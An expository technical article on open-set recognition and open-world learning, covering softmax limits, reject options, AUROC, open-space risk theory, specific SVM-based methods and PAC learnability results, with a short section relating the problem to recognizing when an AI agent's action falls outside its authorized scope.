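# Open-set recognition, open-world learning and their use for deciding what an AI agent is authorized to do

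## What a closed-set classifier assumes and what open-set recognition changes

An ordinary, or closed-set, classifier must assign every input to one of its known classes, the categories for which it had labelled examples in training. In use, it may also receive inputs from unknown classes, which had no examples in training. Open-set recognition is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers that can reject these inputs while still classifying inputs from known classes. Open-world learning adds a further stage, in which someone labels the rejected inputs and the system learns the new classes. Open-set recognition developed in computer vision, where *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first defined the problem formally. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) lists later applications in language processing, face recognition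 and cybersecurity.

### From features to a label

A classifier starts from features, which are numbers that describe an input. For a photograph the first features are the brightness values of the pixels, and a deep neural network turns these, layer by layer, into a list of numbers that track shapes, textures and parts of objects. Each photograph is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature. From the position of the point the network computes a score for every known class, and a last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities. With n known classes and scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

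pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the label is the class with the largest probability.

Suppose a network has three known classes, baseball, hammerhead shark and great white shark, and a photograph gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities would sum to one for any photograph, because each exponential is divided by the total for the known classes. Sun and Dong (2023) point out in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* that this calculation ignores any class outside the list. The 0.67 is therefore the probability that the picture shows a baseball, assuming it shows either a baseball or one of the two sharks.

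Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which would help detect unfamiliar inputs. Subtracting 10 from each score, which gives −8, −9 and −10, leaves the probabilities unchanged. A photograph that fits all three classes badly can therefore get the same 0.67 as one that fits "baseball" well. Sun and Dong report that Dai and colleagues found raw scores better than softmax probabilities for open-set recognition and attributed the difference to this loss of information.

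Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give examples from a network whose 1,000 known classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network labels a picture of rocks, which belong to none of these classes, "baseball" with probability 0.15, and a fish from an unknown class "hammerhead" with probability 0.25. It assigns these labels because it always picks the most probable class, even when that probability is low. A real baseball in the same set of examples scores 0.94 and a real hammerhead 0.57, so a minimum of 0.4 would have caught both mistakes while accepting the real objects. But the set also contains "fooling" images, artificial patterns that look like nothing in particular to people, and these score 1.0 for baseball and 0.98 for hammerhead, higher than the real objects. Bendale and Boult add that only a small fraction of unknown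 inputs get uniformly low probabilities.

The same fault is visible in the feature space. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe closed-set classifiers as dividing the entire space among the known classes, including regions where no training example lies. This helps with new examples of known classes, since a slightly odd hammerhead still falls on the hammerhead side of the boundary, but it leaves no room for anything else. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the point with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. Given dogs on one side and frogs and birds on the other, it draws a plane between them, and everything on the dog side gets the label "dog", at any distance from the nearest actual dog. A raccoon lands there. (The theory of open-space risk starts from the size of that far region.)

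### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

An obvious repair is to add one more class called "other" and fill it with assorted pictures. Whether this works depends on what turns up later, and the survey literature has names for the possibilities. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, take theirs from the remark about "known knowns" by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. Known known classes are the ones with labelled examples, for short the known classes. Known unknown classes supply training examples too, but only as negatives, which is what an "other" class holds. Unknown unknown classes contribute nothing to training, neither examples nor a description. Geng and colleagues illustrate the division with digits and letters: the digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are the known classes, the letters Z, I, J, Q and U serve as known unknowns, and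 the remaining five digits are unknown unknowns that appear only in the test. (They also list "unknown known" classes, which have no examples but do have a description, such as a list of attributes. Those are the subject of zero-shot learning, a separate field.)

A classifier with the five letters in its "other" class learns to tell some digits from some letters. It has no example of a 7, which looks more like a 1 than like a Q. Bendale and Boult make a similar objection to the "other" class, that one can always train with uninteresting examples but never with all possible unknown ones. Scheirer and colleagues quote a line by Zhou and Huang, adapted from Tolstoy: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own ..." Geng and colleagues nevertheless expect known unknowns to shrink the regions that the known classes occupy, which lowers the risk without removing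 it.

Open-set recognition deals with the unknown unknowns. A system must accurately label inputs from known classes and reject the rest, and it can do either well while failing at the other.

### Two reasons to reject

Classifiers that can decline to give a label are much older than open-set recognition. Chow and Hellman both published on them in 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier cannot determine the right label in some region of the feature space, most simply because two known classes overlap there. For example, it might give a blurred photograph of a shark 0.5 for hammerhead and 0.5 for great white, where one of the two is right but the photograph is too blurred to tell which. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. The rocks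 are an example, since neither "baseball" nor any runner-up would have been correct.

Ambiguity and novelty need different remedies. More data can fill a gap in the training set, but when two classes overlap, more photographs of the same kind only confirm the overlap, and the designer needs better features. The two problems are also detected differently. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier usually handles only novelty, because it can only compare the input with the training set. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can catch ambiguity, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on.

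Hendrickx and colleagues use "reject option" for both situations, while Geng and colleagues keep "classification with reject option" for the closed-set case, in which every input comes from a known class and the system declines the doubtful ones. On either usage, a minimum softmax probability mainly tests for ambiguity. Bendale and Boult describe it as rejecting uncertain predictions instead of unknown classes, and *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, says that "uncertain is not unknown". The fooling images are the clearest example, because they belong to no known class but the classifier is highly confident about them. Bendale and Boult still keep a test for uncertainty alongside their test for novelty, because an unknown species of shark may resemble the known sharks too closely for the novelty test alone to reject it.

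Open-set recognition is easily confused with anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines anomaly detection as treating all the normal data as one whole, without identifying which known class an input belongs to. For classification, out-of-distribution detection is nearly the same problem as open-set recognition, but its researchers usually take their unknown inputs from a different dataset and often allow training on example outliers, which open-set recognition researchers discourage.

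### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

Most open-set methods give each input a "known" score, higher for inputs that look more like the training data, and compare it with a threshold. The system accepts and labels inputs that score at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. A false acceptance is an unknown input that the system accepts, and a false rejection is a known input that it rejects. Raising the threshold can only reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections.

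A classifier might score three inputs from known classes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two from unknown classes at 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 gives no false acceptances but falsely rejects the known input at 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 gives no false rejections but falsely accepts the unknown input at 0.5. No threshold avoids both errors, because the unknown input at 0.5 scores higher than the known input at 0.4.

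To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, as *An Intuitive Explanation of ROC and AUC* (2021) also explains. The example has six such pairs (3 × 2). Five are in the right order, and in the other the known input scores 0.4 and the unknown one 0.5, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

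AUROC measures only how well a system separates known from unknown inputs, so it does not penalize a system that accepts a hammerhead as known but labels it "great white". Papers therefore usually report accuracy on the known classes as well. AUROC also does not specify a threshold, and as Geng and colleagues remark, a system in use has to decide about each input. They object to the earlier practice of setting thresholds according to the number of unknown classes in the test, which nobody would know in advance. Their own protocol sets the threshold using known classes alone. During tuning, about two thirds of these classes are treated as known and the rest stand in for unknown ones, and the threshold then stays fixed for the real test. This procedure is fair, but it assumes that the stand-ins resemble the unknown classes the system encounters later.

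### How open a problem is

Tests also differ in how much of what they contain is unknown. Scheirer and colleagues introduced a measure of this, openness, with a formula that uses the number of classes in training, the number in testing and the number the system has to identify. Geng and colleagues found that it can go below zero. With 10 training classes, 15 test classes and 3 classes to identify, it gives 1 − √(20/18), about −0.05, which makes no sense for a quantity meant to start at zero. Their corrected form drops the third number:

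openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

The test classes here include the known ones. If training and testing use the same classes, the fraction is 1 and openness is 0. A common test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses six digits for training and all ten for testing, so openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 0.13.

Performance generally falls as openness rises. On a dataset of letters, Geng and colleagues measured a simple method that models each known class separately. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.6 percent at zero openness to 73.4 percent at an openness of 0.25. But openness depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like. A shark classifier faces the same openness whether the unknown classes are four other species of shark or four kinds of furniture, though the sharks are far harder to reject.

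### Closed and open worlds in logic

The terms "closed world" and "open world" have an older, stricter meaning in logic. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two ways to answer a question from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, any basic statement that doesn't follow from the database counts as false. Under the open-world assumption, the statement stays undecided unless it or its negation follows from the database. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so under the closed-world assumption the flight does not make that connection.

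Reiter gives a smaller example with four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database records that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption the question has no answer, because the database contains no negative facts and c might well teach B without anyone having recorded it. To get "c and d", someone would have to enter every negative fact by hand, and in most domains these far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption saves that work, but Reiter notes that it presumes complete knowledge of the domain. It can also produce contradictions. If a database holds only the statement that a or b has some property, we can't prove that either one has it, so the assumption implies that neither does, which contradicts the statement.

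In machine learning, the closed-world assumption is that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. This differs from the database assumption, under which a query about a missing entry returns "no". A classifier that lacks the right class for an input instead wrongly accepts it as a member of a class it knows.

### From classes to permissions

A similar problem arises for an agent, a system that acts on behalf of a person or organization, called the principal, that sets its authority. The agent's authorization scope is the set of actions that the principal has permitted, expressly or by implication. Suppose a principal tells an agent to book a flight to Toulouse for under 400 euros. Buying a ticket for 350 euros is within the scope, and so, by implication, is entering the principal's name on the booking form. The instruction does not mention paying for a hotel.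 Under one policy, default denial, the agent refuses whatever the principal has not permitted, which treats missing information much as Reiter's airline database does. Under another, the agent leaves the matter undecided and asks. Both policies require the agent to recognize that the hotel is outside its scope, which a closed-set classifier could not do if its classes included only permitted actions. The same two errors can occur here. A false acceptance is an unauthorized action that goes ahead, and a false rejection is an authorized action that the agent refuses. Can an agent treat its authority as a set of known cases, with everything else left open, and notice when it is about to act outside that set?

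## Theory: open-space risk and what bounding it guarantees

The support vector machine labels a raccoon "dog" because its dog region has no outer limit. Scheirer and colleagues turned the size of that region into a quantity that training can reduce. An ideal classifier would minimize its expected error over every input it will receive, but computing that error requires knowing how inputs and labels are distributed. In practice, training minimizes the empirical risk, which is the error on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues point out that the designer also knows where the training examples lie. In open space, far from all of them, there is no good basis for assigning the label of a known class, and a classifier that assigns one anyway runs a risk that the training error does not measure.

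Measuring this risk requires an assumption about what open space contains. Scheirer and colleagues use the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to prefer one. In open space, this makes every label, known or unknown, equally likely at every point. A uniform probability over an infinite space cannot add up to one, so they confine the problem to a large ball and compare volumes inside it. They present the resulting ratio as only one possible definition of the risk. Geng and colleagues call it a qualitative description, because calculating the actual risk would require information about the unknown classes that training does not provide.

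### The definition and the objective

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give a version in which a radius r settles what counts as far. Draw a small ball of radius r around each training example x₁ to x_N of the known classes, and a large ball S that contains all of them and the space around them. Open space O is what remains of S without the small balls:

O = S − (B_r(x₁) ∪ B_r(x₂) ∪ … ∪ B_r(x_N))

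Let f be the recognition function for one known class, positive where the system assigns the label and zero elsewhere. Its open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

If f takes only the values 0 and 1, both integrals are volumes, and the ratio is the share of the labelled region that lies in open space. If f is a graded score, places with high scores count for more.

Reducing this ratio alone would be easy and useless, since a tiny region around a single training example has no open-space risk. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the function, among those the method allows, that minimizes

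R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk and the constant λ sets how heavily training errors count. They also allow hard limits on the training errors, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances for a system that checks faces.

### An example on a line

Suppose there is one feature, the training examples of a class fill the stretch from 1 to 3, r is 0.5, and S runs from −10 to 10. The small balls cover 0.5 to 3.5, and the rest of S is open space. A linear classifier might use the rule "above 0", which assigns 10 units of the line to the class. Of these, 7 are open space (0.5 between 0 and 0.5, and 6.5 between 3.5 and 10), so the risk is 7/10. The table compares this rule with two bands, and repeats the calculation with S running from −100 to 100.

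| Rule | Risk, S from −10 to 10 | Risk, S from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Between 0 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules accept every training example, so they have the same empirical risk. A band from 1.5 to 2.5 would also have no open-space risk, but it would reject half of the training examples if they are evenly spread. Its total would be 0.5 with λ at 1, which is worse than the 0.25 of the band from 0 to 4, but 0.05 with λ at 0.1, which is better.

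The risk of "above 0" depends on the size of S, which the designer picks, and it approaches 1 as S grows. The bands' risks stay the same because the bands are bounded. The half-space's risk also rises with the number of dimensions. Scheirer and colleagues place the training data in a ball of radius a, inside a larger ball of radius b, and treat only the space between the two as open. In d dimensions, a half-space through the common centre then has risk 1 − (a/b)^d. If b is twice a, that is 0.5 in one dimension and 0.999 in ten. One set of image features in their experiments has 3,780 dimensions, where the risk is indistinguishable from 1 even if the outer ball is only one percent wider than the inner one.

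### The 1-vs-Set machine

Scheirer and colleagues' algorithm, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the one that a linear support vector machine finds. It assigns the known class only to points in the slab between the two planes. Training begins with the ordinary support vector machine, which scores each training example by its position relative to the plane. The algorithm places the two planes so that they just enclose the examples of the known class, then moves each plane from one example's score to the next as long as this lowers the objective. Finally, it shifts the planes into the gaps between neighbouring examples, by amounts that the user can set.

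Since the volumes in the risk ratio may be impossible to compute, the algorithm works with widths instead. If w is the width of the slab and w₊ the width that just encloses the known examples, the main part of its risk is

w/w₊ + w₊/w

A slab that is too wide raises the first fraction, and one that is too narrow raises the second. The sum is smallest, at 2, when the slab fits exactly. For the examples between 1 and 3, a slab from 0.5 to 3.5 gives 2.17, while a slab from 0 to 4 gives 2.5, as does one of width 1. Two further terms let the user weight the space next to each plane separately. The near plane faces the other classes, so unknown inputs are more likely to fall there, while new examples of the known class may well fall just beyond the far plane. In the experiments, a tight near plane and a looser far plane typically gave better results.

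Scheirer and colleagues trained the 1-vs-Set machine on photographs from Caltech 256 and took the unknown inputs from ImageNet. In the most open test on 88 classes, training included only three classes of negative examples, and the 1-vs-Set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear support vector machine. They also ran a face-verification test with 12 known people. The two methods performed about equally when the test included only those 12, but their performance differed greatly when it also included strangers.

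The slab is still unbounded when there is more than one feature. Suppose there are two features and the training examples fill the square from 1 to 3 in both directions. A slab that keeps the first feature between 0.5 and 3.5 puts no limit on the second, so it contains the point (2, 1000). To simplify the arithmetic, let S be a square from −10 to 10 in both directions instead of a ball. Within S, the slab covers 60 units of area, about 9 of them within 0.5 of the training examples, so its risk is about 51/60, or 0.85. With S from −100 to 100, the risk is about 0.985. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, also object that each known class still occupies infinite space.

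Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless describe the slab's risk as zero in the limit, because they divide by the volume of the whole ball instead of the volume of the labelled region. In the example, the slab takes up 15 percent of the smaller square and 1.5 percent of the larger one, and its share approaches zero as the square grows. But their own definition divides by the volume of the labelled region, which makes the slab's risk approach 1, just as the half-space's does. The second plane removes most of the labelled space, but what remains is still infinite. Scheirer and colleagues call the machine "only a first step" and propose moving on to curved boundaries, which can enclose the data.

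### Scores that fall with distance

A region closes in every direction if the score behind it falls in every direction. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, built this property into what they call a compact abating probability model, in which the probability of belonging to a class decreases ("abates") as a point moves from known data toward open space. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the formal condition on the score A. For every point x there must be a training example x* such that

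0 < A(x) ≤ Ψ(d(x, x*))

where d is the distance between the two points and Ψ is a continuous, decreasing function whose square has a finite integral. The score may go up and down locally, but it stays under a ceiling that sinks toward zero.

If the system accepts only points that score above some threshold, the ceiling at those points is also above the threshold, so each lies within a certain distance of a training example. Raising the threshold shortens this distance. Once the distance is no larger than r, the whole labelled region fits inside the small balls and the open-space risk is zero.

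Suppose the score on the line is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest training example. A threshold of 0.1 accepts points up to 2.3 away, which gives a risk of 0.55. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the limit to 0.69 and the risk to 0.11, and raising it to 0.61 reduces the limit to just below 0.5 and the risk to zero. A larger S would not change these values. "Compact" refers to the cut-off, because the score counts as zero beyond a fixed distance and the remaining region is closed and bounded.

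Support vector machines can produce such scores if they use a radial basis function kernel. The score is then a constant plus a weighted term for each training example, and each term fades to zero with distance from its example. Far from all the data only the constant is left, so the machine rejects everything there if the constant is negative and accepts everything if it is positive. The kernel alone therefore does not guarantee a bounded region. A one-class support vector machine, which learns from examples of a single class, has positive weights and a negative constant, so its region is bounded.

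### The Weibull-calibrated support vector machine

Scheirer, Jain and Boult combine a one-class machine with a binary one. They turn the binary machine's scores into probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. These values follow a few standard distributions, including the Weibull. Jang and Kim explain that the extremes matter because the threshold between accepting and rejecting usually falls where the lowest scores of the class overlap with the highest scores of everything else.

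In the procedure Geng and Chen describe, the one-class machine first estimates the probability that an input belongs to each class, and the system rules out any class whose estimate is below 0.001. For each remaining class, one Weibull curve, fitted to the scores of the class's own examples, gives the probability that the input belongs with them. A second curve, fitted to the scores of the negative examples, gives the probability that the input does not belong with those. The system multiplies the two probabilities, picks the class with the largest product, and rejects the input if that product is below a second threshold. The one-class check bounds open-space risk because it overrides the binary machine wherever the one-class estimate falls below 0.001. Because this limit is so low, the region the check does not rule out can still be large.

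The second threshold is harder to justify because its recommended value is half the openness of the problem, which, as Geng and Chen point out, is usually unknown. In the test with six known digits out of ten, openness is 0.134 and the threshold is 0.067, so the system rejects an input with a product of 0.06. If only two of the four unknown digits appeared, the threshold would be 0.037 and the system would accept the same input. Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) developed a simpler related method, the PI-SVM, which uses only the probability of inclusion in the class. The research group at the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs (UCCS) says the Weibull-calibrated machine is generally more accurate but requires more computation.

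### Bendale and Boult's two theorems

Bendale and Boult wanted a system that could add classes without lengthy retraining. These machines are poorly suited to that, so the two asked which simpler scores keep the guarantee.

Theorem 1 covers weighted sums of a finite number of compact abating probability models for the same class, with each weight between 0 and 1. For any level δ ≥ 0, some cut-off keeps the open-space risk of the sum at or below δ. Bendale and Boult need to prove this only for δ = 0, since larger values only permit larger regions. By the earlier result, each model has a cut-off distance at which its own risk is zero. The proof applies the smallest of these distances to all the models. The sum is positive only where at least one model is positive, so its labelled region lies within the union of the models' regions, none of which reaches into open space. A finite union of closed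 and bounded regions is also closed and bounded. The same argument works for the maximum of several models.

The distances must be measured from actual training examples. Suppose a class has examples from 1 to 3 and from 7 to 9, and the score falls with distance from their average, which is 5. With a cut-off of 1, the classifier assigns the class to everything from 4 to 6, where there are no examples, so with r at 0.5 the open-space risk is 1. A shorter cut-off leaves the risk at 1. Bendale and Boult's own Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm measures distance from class averages, so the theorem covers it only if training examples lie close around each average.

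Theorem 2 covers systems that transform features before measuring distance. Let T be a linear transformation from n dimensions to m. If a model's open-space risk in the transformed space is at most δ, its risk in the original space is below a constant times δ. If T keeps all the dimensions, it multiplies every volume by the same factor, and the result follows from the definition of the risk. If T drops some of them, it still maps every labelled point in the original open space to a labelled point in the transformed open space. Inside a ball of radius R, each missing dimension adds a length of at most 2R, so the labelled open region has at most (2R)^(n−m) times the volume of its transformed counterpart. If the counterpart has no volume, neither does the original. Otherwise the factor can be very large. For example, it is 8,000 when R = 10 and three dimensions are missing. Bendale and Boult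 acknowledge that the risk may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions.

The theorem also gives very little information about the original space when the transformation drops a dimension, though it is informative when the transformation keeps them all. In the theorem, a transformed point counts as open if any point of the original open space lands on it. Take the square of training examples from 1 to 3 and keep only the first feature. On the resulting line, the band from 0.5 to 3.5 looks like a perfect model. But the point (2, 8) is in the original open space and lands on 2, so 2 counts as open, as does the rest of the band for the same reason. The band's risk is then 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If we instead counted a transformed point as open only when it was far from the transformed training examples, the band would have zero risk on the line while the slab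 above it still had a risk of 0.85, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion.

### Thresholds that do not bound the risk

Bendale and Boult warn that their theorems do not cover every classifier that can reject inputs. The most common exception is a classifier that rejects inputs below a minimum softmax probability. Suppose such a classifier has two known classes whose averages on the line are 2 and 4, and each class's score is minus half the squared distance to its average. An input at 2, in the middle of the first class, has scores of 0 and −2, so the first class gets a probability of 0.88. At −10, where there is no data, the scores are −72 and −98. Both are very low, but softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the first class gets a probability over 0.9999. Any threshold low enough to accept the input at 2 also accepts the input at −10 and every input below it.

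Bendale and Boult tested this on ImageNet, starting with 50 known classes and using 100 unknown ones. A classifier with a softmax threshold performed about as well as the same classifier with no way to reject inputs, and much worse than one with a distance cut-off. They add that softmax probabilities change whenever the system learns a new class, because softmax divides by a total over all known classes, so the meaning of a fixed threshold gradually changes.

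Rejecting inputs near a linear boundary fails because the score falls in only one direction, so the rule still accepts open space on the far side of the class. If the rule "above 0" also rejects everything within 0.5 of the boundary, it becomes "above 0.5". Its risk falls from 0.70 to 0.68 when S ends at 10, and is still 0.97 when S ends at 100. The rejected strip does help with inputs that could belong to either side. Jang and Kim make a related point about deep networks with a single linear output layer, where the score also falls in only one direction. A threshold on the output still divides the feature space with a plane, and so labels regions without any examples.

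### What the bound guarantees

A bound on open-space risk limits how much space carries a known label, but not how many unknown inputs the system accepts, because that depends on where those inputs fall. If an unknown class occupies the stretch from 2 to 3, the band from 0.5 to 3.5 has zero open-space risk and accepts every member of that class. If all the unknown inputs lie below 0, the rule "above 0" has a risk of 0.97 and accepts none of them. Volume would fairly represent false acceptances if unknown inputs were scattered evenly, as the principle of indifference assumes, but members of a class tend to cluster. Geng and Chen illustrate such a case for a nearest-neighbour method, whose boundary around a known class keeps out most of the unknown classes but encloses one.

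The guarantee is therefore useful against far unknowns, which are classes that resemble no known class. The system rejects any whose features lie beyond the cut-off, however many kinds there are. The guarantee protects much less against near unknowns, which closely resemble a known class. The same is true of OpenMax, a method for deep networks. Bendale and Boult (2016) claim to have proved that its open-space risk is also bounded.

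Whether a point is "far" from the training data depends on the chosen feature space. If a network gives a raccoon and a dog nearly the same features, no cut-off can separate them, even though their photographs look different to a person. Rescaling a single feature also changes which points are close together.

The risk depends just as much on the radius r. The band from 0 to 4 has a risk of 0.45 when r is 0.1, 0.25 when r is 0.5, and zero when r is 1, although the classifier makes the same decisions each time. The theory gives no rule for choosing r. Jang and Kim define open space by the network's output instead of by distance. Their open space consists of accepted points whose output is lower than that of any training example, with some margin. If the output rises steadily along the line, the rule "above 1" then has zero risk however far it extends, because every point beyond the training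 examples has a higher output than they do. Low open-space risk under this definition therefore guarantees nothing about inputs far from the data.

Bounding the risk also causes false rejections. Bendale and Boult caution that at the threshold with zero risk there may be "minimal or no generalization". This problem does not appear in the example on the line because the training examples fill the whole stretch from 1 to 3. Suppose instead that there are only three examples, at 1, 2 and 3, and that r is 0.25. A region with zero risk can then contain at most three separate pieces, each 0.5 wide, so it leaves out at least half of the stretch between 1 and 3. It rejects a new member of the class at 1.5. The objective does not count this error, since its second term measures errors only on the training data, and all three training examples are inside the region. Real feature spaces have hundreds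 or thousands of dimensions, so the gaps between examples are far larger in proportion.

In their own experiments, Bendale and Boult tuned the threshold on held-out classes for the best F-measure instead of using the one with zero risk. Thresholds well below the tuned value lost many correct predictions. The theorem established that a zero-risk threshold exists, but its guarantee does not cover the tuned one.

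## Theory: what can be proved about classes that were never sampled

A bound on open-space risk does not by itself limit the number of false acceptances. Can any method trained without examples of unknown classes guarantee few false acceptances and few false rejections?

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a classifier's training photographs show hammerheads and great whites, and one region of the feature space contains none of these photographs. In one world, that region holds tiger sharks, an unknown class. In another, it holds albino great whites, which belong to a known class. A training method receives the same photographs in both worlds, so it produces the same rule. If the rule rejects the region, it falsely rejects every albino great white in the second world. If it accepts the region, it falsely accepts every tiger shark in the first.

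A random training sample limits the harm that a single missing variety can do. If 1 percent of great whites were albino, 300 randomly chosen photographs of them would include no albino with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A variety that a large sample misses is therefore probably rare, and rejecting it causes few false rejections. The harm becomes serious when a class has many rare varieties, because a sample can then miss most of them.

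Suppose a feature space has 10,000 points. Half of them, chosen at random, belong to a known class and the rest to an unknown class, and every point within a class is equally common. A training set of 1,000 known examples covers at most 1,000 of the 5,000 known points, so at least 80 percent of the known inputs in use will fall on points absent from training. Nothing distinguishes these points from the unknown ones. If the method accepts a share s of the points absent from training, then on average over the possible assignments it falsely accepts a share s of the unknown inputs and falsely rejects at least 0.8 × (1 − s) of the known ones. The two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any s, although a rule based on the true assignment would make no errors.

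Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a general version of this argument in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that no fixed number of training examples is enough for every possible world if arbitrarily large sets of points could be split between known and unknown inputs in every possible way, and if the points within each group could have any probabilities.

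### A definition of learnability

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) frames the question in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how much a learner can achieve with a given number of examples. Out-of-distribution detection is the paper's name for the problem.

In their framework, a world consists of a distribution of known inputs with their labels, a distribution of unknown inputs, and the share of unknown inputs in use. For a rule h, let R_in(h) be its error rate on known inputs, including false rejections, and let R_out(h) be its rate of false acceptance. The overall risk gives unknown inputs a weight α:

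R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

The theorist specifies which worlds are possible and which rules the training method can choose from. Open-set recognition is learnable in that setting if there is a method that, in every possible world and for every α from 0 to 1, satisfies

average of R_α(chosen rule) − lowest R_α among the available rules ≤ ε(n)

The average is over random samples of n known inputs, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to hold in every world, which makes the definition demanding. It also has to hold for every α, because the training data gives no information about how common unknown inputs will be. The definition is lenient in that it compares the chosen rule only with the best available one, so a method can satisfy it with a high error rate if all the available rules are poor.

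### What the impossibility theorems assume

Fang and colleagues first consider cases where known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 on a line, and unknown inputs between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts the overlap from 1 to 2 wrongly accepts half of the unknown inputs, and a rule that rejects it wrongly rejects half of the known ones. The first rule is better when α, the share of inputs that are unknown, is below 0.5, and the second is better when α is above 0.5. A method that isn't given α can't match the best rule in both cases.

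This observation leads to a condition that every learnable setting must meet. At each α, the lowest overall risk must equal (1 − α) times the lowest R_in plus α times the lowest R_out. In the example, accepting everything brings R_in to zero and rejecting everything brings R_out to zero, so the condition requires the lowest overall risk to be zero. But at α = 0.5 it is 0.25, so the example fails the condition. If every combination of distributions is possible, some combinations overlap in this way, and learning is impossible unless all the available rules accept exactly the same inputs.

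A second theorem covers worlds without any overlap. It makes three assumptions about the available rules:

- For every point in the feature space, at least one rule rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many points a rule can accept.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Learning is still impossible under these assumptions, even though a finite VC dimension normally makes closed-set learning possible. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to ordinary networks on a continuous feature space.

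Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen this result by removing all restrictions on the rules. They also relax the definition so that the number of training examples can depend on the world, with more allowed in harder worlds. The absence of overlap is still not enough, because any finite sample fits infinitely many possible worlds.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, proves similar impossibility theorems for performance measured by AUROC. Suppose known inputs again fall evenly between 0 and 2, while unknown inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1 in one world and between 1 and 2 in another. The best ranking in the first world rates everything above 1 as more likely to be known than everything below it. Its AUROC is 0.75 in that world and 0.25 in the second. Every ranking averages 0.5 across the two worlds, because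 their unknown inputs taken together have the same distribution as the known inputs.

### Conditions that make learning possible

The simplest way to restore learnability is to assume that every unknown input lies farther than some distance τ from every place where known inputs occur. A method can then accept everything within τ of a training example without any false acceptances. As the sample grows, the accepted region covers more of the known inputs, so false rejections decline. If the designer knows τ, it can also serve as the radius r, which the theory of open-space risk left unspecified.

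Garov and Chaudhuri compare the gap with other assumptions. All of their settings exclude overlap, and the table shows what else they assume.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size can depend on the world | Learnable with one sample size for all worlds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap larger than τ | Yes | Yes, if the width of the known region has a fixed limit |
| A smooth density, for either known or unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, with the same limit |
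| A convex known region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| A convex known region and a continuous distribution of known inputs | Yes | No, even with a limit on width |

Smoothness helps because a density that changes at a limited rate can't drop to zero abruptly. If known inputs are common at some point, they must also occur close to it, so a method can accept inputs near that point. Convexity helps because a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a method can accept everything between its training examples.

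Even where one sample size works for all worlds, it can be very large. Suppose known inputs fill a square with sides of length 2, and τ is 0.5. By area alone, covering the square takes at least six training examples. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes more than 400,000.

Fang and colleagues also find that, for standard neural networks, the absence of overlap is enough if the network is sufficiently large and the feature space has a finite number of points, and is not enough otherwise. Digital images technically form a finite space, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Even in the example with only 10,000 points, 1,000 training examples left at least 80 percent of known inputs on unseen points. The guarantee takes effect only once the sample has covered most of the points, so it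 is of no practical use for images.

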